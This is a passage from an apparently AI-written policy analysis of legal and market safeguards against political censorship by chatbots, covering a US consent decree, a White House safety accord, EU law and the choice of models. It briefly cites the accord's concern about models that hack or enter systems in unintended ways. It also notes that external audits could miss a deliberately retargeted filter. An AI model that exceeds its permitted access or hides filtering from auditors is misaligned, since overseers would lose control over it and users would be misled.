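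The states settled with the Trump administration in March 2026. The consent decree bars the Surgeon General, a public health agency and a cybersecurity agency from using threats of punishment to make social media companies suppress protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms". That wording seems to cover a demand to lower a detector's threshold.

But the decree covers only content posted on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, so it does not apply to a chatbot's private answers. The agencies may still tell a company that a post is wrong if they make no threat. The encyclopedia calls the ban permanent, but Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the accounts of the individual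 plaintiffs and the two states.

A provider that sues can win, though not quickly or completely. In early 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. On 26 March a judge in California blocked the government's measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). AEI attributes the different outcomes partly to the two statutes involved. The California court has since confirmed its view in a fuller ruling. The dispute shows what a company may face if it refuses an official demand, although it was not about filtering political speech.

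The First Amendment doesn't bind private operators or stop a provider from choosing to slant its model. It does bind public bodies, but a court might treat a tax office's chatbot as government speech and let the office choose what it says. Where a state controls the courts, a rule of this kind goes unenforced. An outside court, the European Court of Human Rights, did rule against Russia, but six years after Russia had blocked the three news sites.

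Congress could write a clearer rule for AI. In March 2026, the White House proposed a policy framework that includes free-speech protections and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

### The White House accord and speech

Six US companies have promised new safety controls by the end of January 2027, and nothing in the published descriptions of those controls concerns political speech. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee. The named risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or enter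 technical systems in unintended ways.

The companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. Minimum standards are due a month later. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* again focuses on models that access systems unexpectedly.

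The auditors could do their job well and still miss a political filter. They are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A detector that its designers deliberately retargeted would meet that standard. The accord also doesn't limit detectors to the hazards it lists, which are only a minimum.

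In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope of their own oversight. A company could use that freedom to narrow its audit, but it could also ask its auditor to test for political bias.

### What the EU's two laws require

The EU has the most detailed rules, but it wrote the most useful ones for social media. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry or store other people's content. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

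| Provision | What it requires | Does it reach a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Reasons for restricting a user's content or account, including whether software made the decision | Only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, and doubtful for its own answers |
| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | An internal complaint system, then an outside dispute body | Only on online platforms |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Yearly assessment and reduction of risks, including to free expression and elections | Only on services designated as very large platforms or search engines |
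| DSA, Article 40 | Data for approved researchers who study those risks | Same as Articles 34 and 35 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documents for regulators and a public summary of training content | Yes, through its model, with exemptions for some open models |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assessment and reduction of "systemic risks" | Yes, if its model is among the most capable |

Article 17 concerns information that a user provides, so a social network that deletes a user's protest flyer must give the user reasons. A stand-alone chatbot that declines to write the flyer has not removed anything the user provided, so the user has no clear right to reasons or an appeal. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because the right to an explanation in its Article 86 covers only certain decisions based on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

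By contrast, a very large platform must assess the risks of its features, including any built-in chatbot. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done so for Grok. Recital 119 of the AI Act mentions that chatbots that search the web may also count as search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million for a very large service. The heavier duties on such services start four months after the Commission designates them.

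Ball and Hackemann suggest extending the AI Act's existing requirement that providers disclose training methods and data to the authorities. An extension would need to mention filters explicitly, because Article 53 concerns the model and the basic documents may omit a separate guard model or a blocklist. Article 55 looks more promising, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. But the EU's 2025 code of practice lists only four risks that every signatory must assess (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), so a company would have to identify censorship as a risk on its own.

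In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The access right can therefore be enforced, but the fine came two years after the case opened, and a filter aimed at one election could be introduced and removed in that time. A regulator could also use the DSA itself to push a platform towards filtering lawful political claims, by citing Article 34's reference to risks to "civic discourse".

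The EU rules subject a willing provider to stronger outside scrutiny than any other safeguard here, at least when the service is very large. They do less about small operators. They may also help a little against a member state that has captured its courts, because the Commission supervises the largest platforms and models from Brussels. Article 9 of the DSA also requires national orders against illegal content to state their legal basis and reasons. None of these rules restrain governments outside the EU.

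### A choice of models

Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model will ever be neutral, so they want many models to compete, as newspapers do. A user who suspects one chatbot of bias can then ask another.

Competition produces variety even under censorship, as the wide gap between Baidu-Chat's and Doubao's blocking showed, but that variety is less useful if all the choices have the same slant.

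Users also need to know how the models differ. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of suppressed information and political bias that cover the whole world and measure authoritarian leanings as well as left and right. Existing tests mostly cover one country or a few topics. Ball and Hackemann also recommend teaching people about chatbot censorship, citing evidence that short lessons can help people spot misinformation. Nobody has shown, however, that such lessons help people notice when a chatbot leaves out a fact without saying so.

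Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, widen the choice. Once someone has a copy, no provider or ministry can add a filter to it remotely. Others can also retrain the model, as the US company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But people can also strip out protections against weapons and abuse, which is the main argument against relying on open models. A downloaded model also keeps whatever slant it learned in training, as Frank found with Qwen.

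A choice of models is the best protection against an operator acting alone. It doesn't help when the operator is, for example, a tax office with the only chatbot that can see a citizen's file. It also protects against a single provider willing to censor, if its rivals behave differently. But a determined state can narrow the choice. Ball and Hackemann report that China blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2023. Models that people have already downloaded still work, but using one may be dangerous.

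### Six safeguards, three cases

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that somebody enforces each rule.

| Safeguard | Operator acting alone | Willing provider | State that compels the provider and controls the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Strong if the provider checks operators' settings | Moderate, if the approving body is independent | Weak, because the state writes the list |
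| Published rules and flag rates | Moderate, if they cover operators' settings | Moderate, because lying is risky | Weak, because the state can order a false record |
| Disclosure of requests and notice to users | Moderate, through notices | Weak to moderate, because the provider may keep quiet | Weak, because the state can forbid disclosure |
| Legal limits on state pressure | None for private operators | Weak, because nobody who can sue wants to | None at home |
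| EU laws | Weak | Moderate to strong for very large services | Weak to moderate in a member state, none elsewhere |
| Choice of models | Strong, unless the operator has no rival | Moderate | Weak to moderate, through models people already have |

Ball and Hackemann concede that there is no answer yet in the debate for cases where the state itself is the malicious actor. As a partial remedy, they propose developing tests that don't need the provider's cooperation. Researchers abroad could run such tests on any chatbot they can reach, as Ablove and colleagues did from the United States, and publish the results where the censoring state has no authority. Publication would not remove the filter, but it would let foreign operators avoid the model, and people inside the country might still hear about the results.
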